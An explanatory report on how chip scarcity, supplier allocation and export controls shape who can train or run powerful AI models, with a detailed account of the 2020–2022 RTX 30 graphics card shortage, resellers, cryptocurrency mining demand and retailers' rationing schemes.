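# Hardware scarcity as a control on who can run powerful AI: graphics card shortages, chip allocation and compute-based regulation

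## What it takes to train or run a model, and how chips reach users

Powerful AI models run on specialised chips. When those chips are scarce, whoever allocates them helps decide who can build such a model or run one independently. Graphics card buyers faced shortages from September 2020, AI companies faced them in 2023, and both groups have faced them again in 2025 and 2026. Since 2022 the United States has also deliberately withheld chips through export controls, and researchers have proposed using access to computing power ("compute") as a more general means of regulating AI. How far shortages or regulation can limit who builds or runs these models depends chiefly on how many chips a model needs and how few firms supply them.

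### Why AI runs on graphics chips

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does many calculations in parallel. It was designed for images, which require much the same arithmetic for each of the millions of pixels on a screen. Neural networks, the technology behind current AI, need similar calculations. A network is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and running it means multiplying large grids of those numbers by grids of input and adding up the results. Most of the multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, trace the start of the deep-learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to the first use of GPUs for training. Data centres now buy AI accelerators, chips sold mainly for this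 work, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Gaming cards can still do the same arithmetic on a smaller scale, so a shortage of them can affect AI too.

### What training takes

Training builds a model, and inference runs the finished model to get answers. During training, a language model processes an enormous amount of text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts each next token, and the training program then makes small changes to the model's parameters that would have improved the prediction.

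The unit for counting this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out a rule of thumb that people still use. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs 2 FLOP per parameter. Working backward, to find how each parameter contributed to the error, costs about twice as much again. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or

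training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The rule leaves out a cost that grows with passage length, but this cost is small for large models reading passages of ordinary length. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of training data, applies the same formula but counts only the active parameters in "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the size of the middle model in Meta's Llama 3 family, the rule gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For the largest model in the family, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

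How long a chip takes to perform a given number of FLOP depends on its speed. On paper, an H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second at the precision usual in training. No real run reaches that, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports 558 trillion on its H100s. Meta got about 400 trillion per chip when it ran one job on 16,384 H100s. At Meta's rate of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.6 × 10^10 seconds of chip time, or roughly 4.4 million hours. A single H100 would need about 500 years, a server with eight would need more than 60, and a cluster the size of Meta's would finish in 11 days. The faster rate brings the total down to 3.1 million hours, which is still more than 350 years on a single H100.

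These figures probably understate what an outsider would need, because they cover one successful run and leave out the experiments that come before it. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to such work, not to final training runs. The chips also need very fast links between them. A model in training takes up far more memory than its parameters alone, so engineers split it across many chips, which then have to exchange results constantly. Meta's cluster used 400-gigabit connections between GPUs. A warehouse of gaming cards with the same total computing speed on paper would train a model much less well.

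### What inference takes

For someone who only wants to run the model, the first obstacle is memory. Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits (two bytes), so 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB. Rounding each one to 4 bits, called quantisation, shrinks the weights to 35 GB with some loss of accuracy. The largest consumer graphics cards have 24 to 32 GB of memory, or VRAM, and an H100 has 80 GB. The full version therefore needs two H100s. The 4-bit version fits easily on one H100 and is slightly too large for the biggest gaming card, but it can be split across two gaming cards.

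While generating text, a model needs memory for its weights and for intermediate results from every token in the conversation so far. Based on the dimensions Meta published for its 70-billion-parameter model, these results take up about a third of a megabyte per token at 16 bits. A short exchange adds little, but a conversation at the model's limit of 128,000 tokens would add more than 40 GB.

The arithmetic is light by comparison. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it should take 2 FLOP per parameter per token. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports processing 1.56 billion tokens with a 4-bit Llama model of this size using about 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 140 billion per token, which matches that estimate. A thousand-token answer then takes 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP, which an H100 could do in a third of a second at the speed assumed above. In practice it takes longer,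 because the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each new token, and this is slower than the arithmetic. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of very fast memory chips beside the processor.

A single answer takes little compute, but the total is large for a popular service. The training run in the example takes as much compute as about 45 billion answers of a thousand tokens each, so a service with a billion users would match it after giving each user 45 answers. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between inference and R&D.

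Scarcity therefore affects training and running a model differently. Training a model of this size requires thousands of linked accelerators, whatever happens to the price of gaming cards. Running one privately is within or just beyond a determined hobbyist's means, depending on what a card with enough memory costs that month. What a hobbyist can do also changes as newer small models match what only large ones could do before.

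### From designer to user

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, owns no chip factories. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists the firms that make its products. Foundries, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung, etch the circuits onto silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory. For accelerators, a packaging process called CoWoS then mounts the processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a common base. Both CoWoS and HBM limited supply in 2023. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble and test the products.

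From there, gaming cards and accelerators take different routes. Nvidia sells the chips for gaming cards to board makers such as Asus and Palit, which add the circuit board and cooler and put their own brand on the box. The board makers sell to distributors, which sell to shops. Accelerators mostly go through server builders to cloud providers, which rent them out, or to large companies that keep them for their own use.

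A few companies dominate several stages of the AI chip supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. TSMC had 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its share of AI chips is probably higher, because that figure includes older and simpler products. Sastry and colleagues cite a TSMC share of about 90% for the advanced processes of 2020, and put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design above 90%. SK Hynix had 50% of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, as SamMobile (2026) reported. The same three firms made 87% of ordinary memory chips in that quarter, according to the shares in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*,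 so gaming cards and AI accelerators can compete for the same suppliers' output even when their processors are unrelated.

There are far more board makers, distributors and shops, but none of them has much influence over how many chips are supplied. At the end of the data-centre supply chain, ownership is again concentrated in a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Even OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use. A small laboratory looking for a few hundred accelerators will therefore probably deal, directly or through an intermediary, with a company that has its own AI products.

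### Why shortages arise

Chips are always scarce in the economist's sense, because they aren't free, but a shortage means that people want to buy more at the going price than there is for sale. Suppose a maker has 1,000 cards and recommends a list price of $700, and 3,000 people want one at that price. If the price rose to $1,100, 2,000 of them would drop out and the cards would just sell out, so $1,100 is the market-clearing price. Holding the price at $700 leaves 2,000 people willing to pay it but unable to get a card. It also makes each card worth $400 more than its buyer paid. Scalpers profit from this difference by buying at list price during a shortage and reselling for more.

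More production would close the gap, but not quickly. Nvidia reports that lead times have exceeded 12 months, and it has paid premiums and deposits to secure capacity. It often cannot cancel those orders. If demand has fallen by the time the chips arrive, the company has to cut prices or write off stock. Demand for GPUs has collapsed before, when cryptocurrency miners lost interest. Nvidia therefore has good reason to order somewhat cautiously during a boom.

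Chip makers probably don't raise list prices during a shortage partly because they announce them at launch, before they know how strong demand will be, and partly because customers who feel cheated may not buy the next generation. A maker that expects the boom to pass may prefer a few months of empty shelves to a reputation for gouging. Board makers and shops have less to lose and often charge more than the recommended price, so retail prices tend to rise unevenly toward what buyers will pay, with different sellers collecting the difference.

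### Five ways to share out what there is

The simplest way to allocate chips is by price, with each chip going to whoever pays most, whether at an auction or on a resale site. If price doesn't decide who gets a chip, a seller needs another method, such as a queue or a lottery. A queue favours people who can wait or who got there first. Large buyers face queues too, and Sastry and colleagues describe companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waiting months or years for large orders. A lottery ignores both money and speed, which makes it look fair, but someone who can enter many times has an unfair advantage.

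Allocation by relationship is harder to see from outside. The supplier chooses whom to serve, and may favour customers who order in bulk, pay in advance or have bought for years. This sort of allocation matters most for accelerators. Nvidia's four or five largest customers have brought in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI estimates that the big cloud companies pay less per chip than the average customer, which suggests that Nvidia does not simply sell to the highest bidder. Antitrust authorities in the US, China, Britain, South Korea and the EU have asked Nvidia how it allocates supply, among other things. Nvidia is also a customer itself, and lists among its risks that a foundry might put another customer's orders first.

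The last method is licensing, in which a public authority decides who may buy. In February 2026, for instance, the US government allowed Nvidia to ship small amounts of its H200 accelerator to specific customers in China. Allocation usually combines several of these methods, so a buyer with a licence still has to find the money and wait for delivery.

### De facto and deliberate control

All five methods leave some people without chips, but the reason matters. De facto control is a limit that arises from circumstances, such as a shortage, rather than from a rule made for the purpose. Sastry and colleagues give an early example: the first groups to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, either had plenty of compute or had large grants from organisations that did. Nobody had decided that only such groups should have a model like it. Deliberate control means restricting chips, or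 their use, to affect who can do what with AI. Export controls are the main example in force, and a proposed licence for very large training runs would be another.

A supplier's allocation falls between the two. Nvidia chooses its customers, but for commercial reasons, and any effect on who can build AI is a by-product. It seems best to count this as de facto control, though the supplier could adopt other aims or a government could give it some.

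Doubling the supply of chips would loosen or remove a limit caused by a shortage, but a legal restriction would stay in place. In April 2025, for example, the US government began to require a licence for exports to China of the H20, an accelerator less powerful than Nvidia's best. Nvidia then took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. H20s were not scarce at that point, but the rule limited who could have them.

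Shortages and rules also differ in whom they keep from getting chips. In a shortage, access depends on money, patience or connections, regardless of what people plan to do with the chips, so a careful university group can go without while a reckless company gets them. Regulators can at least write rules that target the risk, though they may target it badly. Both kinds of control work because two users cannot have the same chip's time at once and whoever holds the chip can cut others off, whereas data, algorithms and trained models can be copied at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues base their case for regulating compute on these facts. Control is therefore much firmer over training, which needs thousands of accelerators in one place, than over inference with a model that anyone can download and compress to fit on a couple of gaming cards.

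## The graphics card shortage that began with the RTX 30 launch in September 2020

Nvidia announced its RTX 30 series gaming cards on 1 September 2020. The $699 RTX 3080 was due on sale on 17 September, and the $1,499 RTX 3090 and $499 RTX 3070 were to follow. Nvidia advertised up to twice the performance of the previous generation, and reviewers were enthusiastic. For more than a year afterwards, most people who wanted one of these cards at list price couldn't get it. This was de facto control, because nobody had decided who should go without. The shortage is also unusually well documented, because resale sites publish their completed sales.

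### The launch

Nvidia planned to open sales on its own website at 6 a.m. Pacific time. According to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 3080 Launch* (2020), a Q&A posted four days later, more than ten times the traffic of the previous launch arrived at once. The store became very slow, and an error kept sales from starting. Shoppers saw the page go straight from "notify me" to "out of stock". Legit Reviews' *GeForce RTX 3080 Sales Demand Unprecedented* (2020) reports that the traffic also took down the whole site of Newegg, a large American retailer, and that people on Nvidia's site could put a card in their cart but not pay for it. By the time the pages seemed to work again, every model had sold out. Nvidia had held back its e-mail alerts until it fixed the error, so most people opened them too late.

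Some customers were bots, programs that watch a shop's page and complete a purchase faster than a person can. Nvidia's store did not ask buyers to pass a CAPTCHA, the usual test for telling people from programs. Bot owners posted pictures of inboxes full of confirmed orders. Nvidia denied that bots had taken all the stock and said it had cancelled hundreds of orders by hand before they shipped. It apologised and admitted that it and its partners had underestimated demand. Freedman reported in *Nvidia Posts RTX 3080 FAQ* that some frustrated buyers published their own bots to compete with the resellers.

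Better retail websites would have made the launch fairer but wouldn't have increased the supply of cards. Nvidia said that over 50 major retailers had stock on the day. Guru3D's *GeForce RTX 3080 and 3090 stock allocations are unprecedented low* reported that the seven or so main American retailers had received about 100 cards each. The Danish retailer Proshop published figures showing that by 7 October it had 3,435 orders for the RTX 3080 and had received 344 cards. It could fill only 8% of the orders, according to TechRadar's *Danish retailer Proshop was only able to fill 8%*, because it had more cards than orders for some versions. For the RTX 3070, which Nvidia postponed to 29 October, Proshop had ordered 4,280 cards and was getting 106, as Guru3D's *Will GeForce RTX 3070 Stock Be Any Good?* reported.

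Bots on Proshop's website could not have bought cards that never reached its warehouse. A few cards may have been diverted earlier in the supply chain. Ehrhardt notes in *Major Danish Retailer Says It Has Only Received 4%* that a subsidiary of the board maker MSI had been selling RTX 30 cards on eBay at marked-up prices while Proshop was still waiting for MSI to fill its orders.

### What resellers earned

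The best public data on resale come from the data engineer Michael Driscoll, who explains his method in *An analysis of the $82 million eBay Scalping Market*. He wrote a program to collect eBay's sold listings in the United States, and later added sales on StockX, a resale site that checks goods before sending them to buyers. He excluded sales below list price and listings with words such as "picture" or "box only", because some sellers were offering empty boxes or photographs of cards. He also checked suspicious accounts by hand.

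By late January 2021, Driscoll had counted sales of 49,580 RTX 30 cards for a total of $61.5 million. (The rows of his tables add up to 49,680.) He estimated that resellers made about $15.2 million in profit and that eBay, PayPal and StockX took $6.8 million in fees. His eBay figures for each card are below, with an average profit calculated from his totals.

| Card | List price | Sold on eBay | Median resale price | Median in the last week | Estimated profit per card |
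|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | $399 | 5,539 | $667 | $800 | $176 |
| RTX 3070 | $499 | 11,684 | $809 | $867 | $179 |
| RTX 3080 | $699 | 14,066 | $1,300 | $1,449 | $449 |
| RTX 3090 | $1,499 | 7,775 | $2,159 | $2,109 | $375 |

The 14,066 RTX 3080 cards sold for $19.2 million, or about $1,368 each, slightly more than the median because some sold for much higher prices. Subtracting the $699 list price and the platforms' cut of about $159 leaves $510 per card, but Driscoll estimated a profit of only $449. The remaining $61 is probably sales tax and postage. He assumed a tax rate of 6.25%, or $44 on a $699 card, and a typical shipping cost would roughly account for the rest.

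The profit figure is less certain than the prices. Driscoll assumed that every reseller had paid the base list price, but some versions cost more, such as an Asus RTX 3080 he mentions that was listed at $850. A reseller who paid that much earned about $150 less than Driscoll estimated. However, he also had no data from Craigslist, Facebook Marketplace or private forums, where sellers avoid eBay's fees. He conservatively guessed that the whole resale market was at least two to five times as large as what he could see, and suspected it was ten times or more.

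Press reports also confused sales with profit. Tom's Hardware, for instance, wrote that scalpers had "made" $10.3 million from the RTX 3080. That figure was an earlier total of sales, and Driscoll estimated the profit, before eBay's fees, at about half of it.

Most of these sellers were not large operations. Just over a third had sold only one or two cards, and 22% had sold just one. Driscoll's impression was that many people had been lucky enough to get a card and then decided they would rather have the money. His figures show that casual reselling was common, but they don't show who sold most of the cards. Among 100 sellers, the 35 smallest might have sold 50 cards between them, and one person with a good bot could match that.

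### Whether resellers caused the shortage

Jon Peddie Research, which has tracked card sales since the 1980s, counted 11.0 million graphics cards shipped worldwide in the last quarter of 2020, Dow reported in *Supply shortages and mining batter the AIB market*. Driscoll's 49,580 cards are less than half a percent of that total.

This comparison makes resellers look less important than they were. The 11.0 million includes cheap and older cards that few people were reselling, and it covers the whole world, while Driscoll's eBay search covered one country. Tom's Hardware's *2020 GPU Sales Failed to Impress, Despite Record Demand* puts Nvidia's part of the total at 9.13 million, but the RTX 30 share of those is unknown. If the resale market was five times what Driscoll saw, resellers handled about 11% of the new cards if the RTX 30 share was a quarter, and 27% if it was a tenth. Either would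 be enough to affect someone trying to buy a card from an online shop.

Even at 27%, resellers would not have caused the shortage. A reseller keeps a card from users only while it sits unsold, and Driscoll counted completed sales, so each of those cards reached a buyer. Thousands of sellers were also competing with one another, so they were unlikely to be holding the price up together. Buyers paid $1,300 for an RTX 3080 because there weren't enough cards for everyone willing to pay $699. Resellers moved cards from people who were quick or lucky to people who would pay more, and kept much of the difference. They probably made things somewhat worse by using bots and by giving people who didn't need a card a reason to join the queue.

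### How mining created demand

Gamers were also competing with cryptocurrency miners, who used the cards to earn income. Ethereum, the largest cryptocurrency network after Bitcoin, then paid people to maintain its public record of transactions with their computers. McDonald explains how this worked in *Ethereum Emissions* (2021). Computers raced to guess a large, effectively random number. About every 13 seconds, one guessed correctly, and its owner added the next block of transactions to the record and received a reward in ether, Ethereum's currency. When more computers joined, the network made the number harder to guess to keep that rate steady, so each miner's share of the rewards shrank.

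A miner's income therefore depended on the hash rate, the number of guesses made per second. Bitcoin miners had long since moved to chips that can only mine, but Ethereum's puzzle relied heavily on fast access to memory, which graphics cards already have. Most Ethereum mining ran on graphics cards, with only a few specialised machines in use. Anyone with a spare gaming card could mine, though most of the network's hash rate came from computers with about six cards.

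Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, gives a simple formula for what a miner should be willing to pay for a card, leaving out electricity:

highest price worth paying = hash rate × ether earned per unit of hash rate per day × days of mining × price of ether.

The price of ether rose steeply in late 2020, passed $1,400 in January 2021 and peaked at about $4,000 in May. Miners earned a record $800 million in January, according to The Block's *Ethereum's $800 million January mining revenue surpasses 2018 highs* (2021). The whole network rarely made more than about 350 trillion guesses a second that month, according to Cavicchioli's *New ATH for Ethereum's hashrate* (2022). An RTX 3080 makes about 98 million guesses a second, so its share of January's revenue would have been a little over $7 a day. At that rate, before electricity costs, a card bought at list price would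 pay for itself in just over three months, and one bought from a reseller for $1,300 in about six. Miners could therefore see $1,300 as a reasonable investment and buy cards that gamers considered far too expensive.

Wilson tested whether miners were setting the price of graphics cards. If they were, resale prices should follow the price of ether only for the cards that gave the most hash rate per dollar. Wilson compared daily prices on StockX from June to the start of September 2021. A 1% rise in ether was associated with a 0.22% rise in the price of the RTX 3080 and a 0.19% rise for the RTX 3060 Ti, the two cards that gave the most hash rate per dollar. Wilson found no significant relationship for the RTX 3070 or 3090.

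That pattern fits the theory, but the effect is small. In Wilson's formula, a 1% rise in the price of ether should raise the card's price by 1%, but movements in ether accounted for less than 8% of the daily variation in the RTX 3080's price. Card prices may have taken longer than a day to adjust. The study also begins nine months after the launch, so it can't establish what caused the shortage.

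### How many cards went to miners

The most often repeated estimate comes from *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*, in which Jon Peddie calculated that miners and speculators took about 25% of the cards shipped in the first quarter of 2021, or 700,000 high-end and midrange cards worth about $500 million.

Nobody counted these cards directly. Peddie's firm tracks the attach rate, which is the ratio of graphics cards sold to PCs sold. A gamer usually buys a card with or for a PC, whereas a mining company puts many cards in a bare rack, so when the attach rate jumps above its usual trend, Peddie attributes the extra cards to miners. The rate had risen to 70% in the mining boom of 2016 to 2018, later fell to 25%, and had recently gone back up to 50%.

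The 25% doesn't match total shipments for that quarter. Peddie's firm counted 11.8 million cards, as Dow reported in *Graphic Add-In Board shipments Lift-off in Q1'2021*, and 700,000 is only 6% of that. It is 25% of 2.8 million, which is probably Peddie's figure for the part of the market he analyzed, high-end and midrange cards excluding workstations and notebooks. The gap between his two attach rates is also 25 percentage points, but a rise from 25% to 50%, taken literally, would mean that half the cards were extra. PC Gamer's *Cryptominers grabbed 25% of all GPUs at the start of 2021* presented the 25% as a share of all GPUs sold, which is about four times too high if the 700,000 is right.

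One weakness of the method is that the attach rate also rises when people buy fewer PCs. Dow gives about 29 million desktop PCs and 11 million cards for the last quarter of 2020, a rate of 38%. In the next quarter, shipments of desktop processors fell by 23.1%. If PCs fell by the same proportion, to about 22 million, an unchanged 11 million cards would have raised the rate to 49% with no extra sales to miners. The actual 11.8 million cards would make it 53%. On these figures, the drop in PCs caused roughly 11 of the 15 points of increase. The rate had also been 51% in the third quarter of 2020, before the steep rise in ether. Gamers who put new cards in old PCs raise the rate too. The model can also understate mining, because Peddie admits that it cannot detect people who mined on their gaming PCs.

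The network's hash rate gives a rough check on Peddie's figure of 700,000 cards. The Block's *Ethereum's mining difficulty and hashrate touch new all-time highs* (2020) put the rate at 285 trillion guesses a second on 30 November 2020, and F2Pool's *Bitcoin difficulty and hashrate hit new all-time highs* (2021) put it at about 470 trillion by 23 March 2021. An RTX 3060 Ti or 3070 makes about 60 million guesses a second, so the increase equals the output of some 3 million such cards, and 700,000 would supply less than a quarter of it. In NVIDIA's *NVDA Q4 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), finance chief Colette Kress said she suspected that miners had restarted idle machines as well as buying new GPUs and specialised chips, so old equipment may explain part of the gap. Still, Peddie's figure looks more likely to be too low than too high.

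Kress said Nvidia could not accurately track who ended up with its chips once the board makers had bought them. She cited analysts' estimates that mining had brought Nvidia $100 million to $300 million in the quarter to January 2021, or 4% to 12% of its gaming revenue.

A later and much larger estimate comes from Bitpro Consulting, which calculated that Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on GPUs from late 2020 to early 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* divided that by the average price of a card to get about 14 million cards. The article calls this roughly 10% of all separate GPUs, including those in laptops, but it is 19% of the 73.55 million desktop cards shipped in that time. Ethereum's hash rate also rose from 285 trillion to 1,000 trillion guesses per second by January 2022, which would take about 12 million cards making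 60 million guesses per second each. Both calculations are crude, and reused cards could make the true number much lower. It seems plausible that miners bought between a tenth and a fifth of desktop cards over the whole boom, and a higher share of the fast ones that gamers also wanted.

### The pandemic, production and tariffs

Demand from people stuck at home was already high when the RTX 30 cards arrived. Graphics card shipments rose 13.4% in the third quarter of 2020, according to CGW's *COVID-19 & Games Drive AIB Market to New Heights* (2020), and worldwide PC shipments in the fourth quarter were 10.7% higher than a year before. Dow thought lockdowns had made the home PC a workplace and often the main source of entertainment. By mid-2021, Peddie was less convinced, arguing that people who needed equipment for working from home should already have bought it. That is a fair point about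 office work, but it applies less well to gamers who had been trying to buy a card since September 2020.

Nvidia could not increase production quickly. A modern chip takes about three months to make, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia RTX 30 Series to Be in Short Supply Into 2021*, so chips ordered in the week of the launch would have been finished around Christmas at the earliest. In NVIDIA's November *Earnings Call Transcript* (2020), Kress said that demand had exceeded "even our bullish expectations" and blamed limited capacity across the industry. Nvidia had also been running down stocks of its previous generation to make room for the new one, which left few older cards for buyers who could not get a new one.

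AMD, Nvidia's only rival in desktop cards, couldn't fill the gap because it also needed its share of factory capacity for processors and for the chips in the new PlayStation and Xbox. It shipped about 1.87 million desktop GPUs in the last quarter of 2020, 780,000 fewer than in the quarter before. Other parts were short too. Peddie reported in 2021 that the prices of memory, voltage regulators and other components had risen since the start of the year, some by as much as 70%.

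The United States also charged a 25% duty on Chinese imports, and some sellers raised their card prices in January 2021, as Thubron reported in *Scalpers sold over 53,000 new Nvidia/AMD cards worth $65 million*. Driscoll found that resale prices rose 6% to 25% at about the same time and blamed the duty. But the duty came months after the shortage began and did not apply to Proshop's customers in Denmark. A higher retail price should also narrow the gap between retail and resale prices, making reselling less attractive.

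Miners' demand may also have raised the resale prices Driscoll tracked. The price of ether more than doubled between the end of November and January. Only the RTX 3090's resale price did not rise, though a duty should have affected it too, and Wilson later found that card to be the worst value of the four for mining. Driscoll suggested that the RTX 3090 was already so expensive that most people who felt they needed one had bought it, which is also possible.

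The first shortage was probably due mainly to an attractive new product, people at home with money to spend, and a supplier that could not make more cards for several months. An RTX 3080 already sold on eBay for about 180% of its list price at launch and 220% in October, when the steep rise in ether was only starting. By Christmas it had dropped to about 170%. Total card shipments in the last quarter of 2020 were 6.5% lower than a year earlier, which also suggests that supply was limited.

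Graphics card shipments rose from 41.5 million in 2020 to 49 million in 2021, and first-quarter shipments were 24.4% higher than a year earlier. Resale prices also rose, with the RTX 3080 averaging $1,661 on StockX from June to September, so demand must have grown. At the larger estimate of 14 million cards in six quarters, miners were buying about 9.5 million a year, more than the increase in annual shipments. Miners were probably a large part of the reason the shortage lasted. Tom's Hardware argued in early 2021 that miners and scalpers were not the key reasons for the shortage, which was reasonable for 2020.

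### Older cards, and who went without

Older cards became more expensive during the shortage, although a new generation usually makes them cheaper and so easier to buy for people with less to spend. Driscoll found that resale prices across Nvidia's four previous series had risen by 33% to 100% since the RTX 30 launch. The GTX 16 series, budget cards from 2019, went up by 50% to 60%. The GTX 10 series, from 2016, held steady at first and then rose by about half in the new year. A few GTX 900 cards, more than five years old, nearly doubled in price, though they still cost far less than when they were new.

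Large customers could get cards more easily. Dow reported that PC makers with contracts received their allocated cards from Nvidia and AMD, while bots and scalpers bought cards sold separately as soon as they appeared. Someone who couldn't find a card in a shop might therefore still find one in a complete PC.

The shortage hardly affected the companies building large AI systems. They used the A100, Nvidia's main accelerator at the time, which TSMC made, while Samsung made the RTX 30 processors. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2021 was $1.9 billion, nearly double the figure a year earlier, though part of the increase came from an acquisition.

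The shortage caused trouble for students, hobbyists and small research groups who trained or ran modest neural networks on gaming cards. The RTX 3090 was the most useful card in the series for them because it had 24 GB of memory, but at Driscoll's median price it cost $660 more than Nvidia had advertised.

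## How sellers and Nvidia rationed graphics cards, and how the shortage ended in 2022

Selling RTX 30 cards first come, first served had favored buyers with bots, so American sellers tried other ways to allocate them. Newegg held a lottery, the board maker EVGA kept a waiting list, and the electronics chain Best Buy gave tickets to people queuing outside its stores. Nvidia tried to make its gaming cards less useful to cryptocurrency miners. The shortage lasted until mining income collapsed in 2022.

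### Newegg's lottery and its bundles

In a February 2021 press release, Newegg described its new lottery, the Newegg Shuffle. On weekday mornings, customers marked the products they wanted, Newegg drew names at random, and the winners had three and a half hours to pay. A fast bot no longer had an advantage, but someone with ten accounts would have ten chances. Newegg said it was removing duplicate accounts and banning people who used automated software.

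About 100,000 people entered each drawing. Tom's Hardware based the headline *Your Odds of Winning Newegg Shuffle Are Just 0.01%* on that number, but one winner in 100,000 is 0.001%, and Newegg usually offered many cards. Tom's Hardware's graphics card specialist had entered close to 150 drawings, asking for every item each time, and had won four times. That is about one in 40, though four wins are too few for a reliable estimate. Three wins were for bundles costing well over $2,000.

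In a bundle, the winner had to buy something else with the card, such as a motherboard or a monitor. This works much like a price rise, since a shop that doesn't want to charge $1,100 for a $700 card can add a $400 monitor that the buyer may not need. Bundles probably kept some scalpers away by making resale less profitable, but they also made the card more expensive for everyone else. Tom's Hardware found that by April 2021, cards in the Shuffle often cost more than the same cards on eBay. The deals evidently varied, since one reader reported winning an RTX 3060 and a monitor for several hundred dollars less than the card alone cost on eBay.

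The extras Newegg bundled with cards included two Gigabyte power supply models that tended to fail violently. About half of the ten or more units in one set of tests failed this way, according to TechRadar's *Reports suggest some Gigabyte power supplies can blow up*, and buyers had trouble returning the power supply without also returning the card. Newegg later offered to take back the affected models, according to HotHardware's *Newegg Begins Return Service For These Exploding Gigabyte PSUs*.

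Newegg paused the lottery after 22 February 2022. The last drawing offered an Asus RTX 3080 Ti for nearly $2,000, while Nvidia's own version had a list price of $1,199. Tom's Hardware's *Newegg Says Curiously Dormant Shuffle Will Return* noted that cards were often cheaper on eBay by then, so there was little reason to enter.

### EVGA's waiting list

EVGA, which sold cards directly to customers as well as through shops, ran a waiting list. Under the rules EVGA (2020) posted on its forum that October, a customer signed up for a particular card, received an e-mail when one became available, and then had 20 hours to buy it. In *I just bought a $329 Nvidia RTX 3060 for $329*, Hollister (2021) describes joining the list on the day the RTX 3060 went on sale and hearing from EVGA almost nine months later, when the card was selling for more than $700 on eBay.

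EVGA let each customer on its waiting list buy one card per part number. It sold several versions of each card, so a patient buyer could sign up for all of them and resell the extras. In September 2021 EVGA closed the list to new entries, and soon afterwards it moved people who had not yet bought a card ahead of those who had. Customers who had waited under the old rules objected to the retroactive change, and EVGA quickly reversed it. Instead, it counted only each customer's two oldest entries and checked buyers by text message to catch bots.

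EVGA had begun with a queue, but in January 2022 it started ranking new entries by a loyalty score. Customers earned points by registering EVGA products they had bought in the past three years, by taking part in an earlier rewards scheme, and by being helpful on the company's forum. Sign-up date only broke ties, so a newcomer who signed up on the first day could rank behind a regular customer who signed up months later. The score counted up to six graphics cards, so a miner who already owned six could outrank a gamer who had none.

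### Best Buy's tickets and membership fee

Best Buy was the only American shop selling Nvidia's own-brand cards, the Founders Editions, and it charged list price for them. During 2021 it held several in-store sales. Staff gave each person in the queue one ticket, which guaranteed the chance to buy a card, as Tom's Hardware reported before the 20 July sale. Because buyers had to queue in person, they couldn't use bots or hold two places at once.

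On 26 August a Best Buy in Fort Collins, Colorado, had 120 cards for perhaps 200 people, some of whom had arrived at 11 a.m. the day before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Despite 17K Ampere Card Restock, Gamers Line Up at Best Buy*. The chain had 17,000 cards across the country. At 120 each, that would supply about 140 of its roughly 1,000 stores, so many Americans had no chance of getting a card. Selling the cards in stores favoured people who lived near a store that had them and could queue overnight before a working Thursday. Some of these people were probably resellers, since an RTX 3060 Ti that cost $400 in the store sold for about $930 on eBay, a profit of more than $400 after fees.

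In February 2022 Best Buy tried selling cards online only to members of its Totaltech programme, which cost $199 a year and so added half to the price of a single RTX 3060 Ti. Tom's Hardware's *Best Buy's $200 GPU Paywall Helped Scalpers, Not Gamers* reported that one reseller boasted of buying 28 cards by ordering one of each model in turn, which would spread the fee to about $7 a card. The reseller was advertising a group for other scalpers and may have exaggerated. Even so, a flat fee adds less to the price of each card the more cards someone buys, and Best Buy's limit of one per model had the same weakness as EVGA's. Resellers could make $400 or more on each card, which made it worthwhile for someone to get around almost any rule.

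### The driver licence

Nvidia had tried to control how people used its gaming cards well before the shortage. Around December 2017 it changed the licence for its GeForce driver, the software a computer needs to make full use of the card, to forbid use in data centres. The new clause exempted "blockchain processing", so a company could use gaming cards in a data centre to mine cryptocurrency but not to train neural networks. *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post on the forum of the GPU server company Lambda, dates the change to 30 November, but The Register's *Nvidia* (2018) reports that a copy of the licence from 31 December still lacked the clause.

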